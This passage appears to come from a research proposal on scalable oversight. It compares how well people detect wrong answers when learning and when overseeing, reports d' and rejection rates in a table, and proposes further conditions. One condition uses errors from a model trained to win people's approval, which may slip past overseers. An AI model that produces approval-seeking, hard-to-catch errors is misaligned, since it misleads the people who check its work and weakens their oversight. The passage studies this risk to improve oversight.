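| Result | *d′* | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning task | 1.3 | 1% | 15% |
| Oversight task, if people only become more suspicious | 1.3 | 15% | 60% |
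| Oversight task, if they also judge better | 2.2 | 15% | 88% |

In the second row, overseers catch four times as many errors as learners but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity). That result would support applying the student experiments' findings on sensitivity to overseers, but not their detection rates. The third row would mean that students can judge answers much better than they usually do, and that their results are a poor guide to oversight. With 200 people starting each task, the researchers would have 800 judgments of wrong answers per task, which should be enough to tell these outcomes apart.

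Learners might also notice an error and not bother to report it. To check for this, the researchers could follow each answer with a problem that learners would get wrong if they believed the error. At the end, they could ask learners, without advance warning, how likely each answer was to be right. If learners rated the wrong answers they hadn't reported as much less likely to be right than the correct ones, they had noticed more errors than they reported. The researchers would then have to tell everyone which answers were wrong, so that nobody left with false beliefs about statistics.

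A second group could do both tasks with half of the answers wrong, which would show how much the high error rates in earlier experiments had inflated the students' results. A third group could do them with errors produced by a model trained to win people's approval. If overseers judged better than learners when the errors were accidental but no better when the errors came from this model, looking for errors would protect people least in the case that scalable oversight is meant for.
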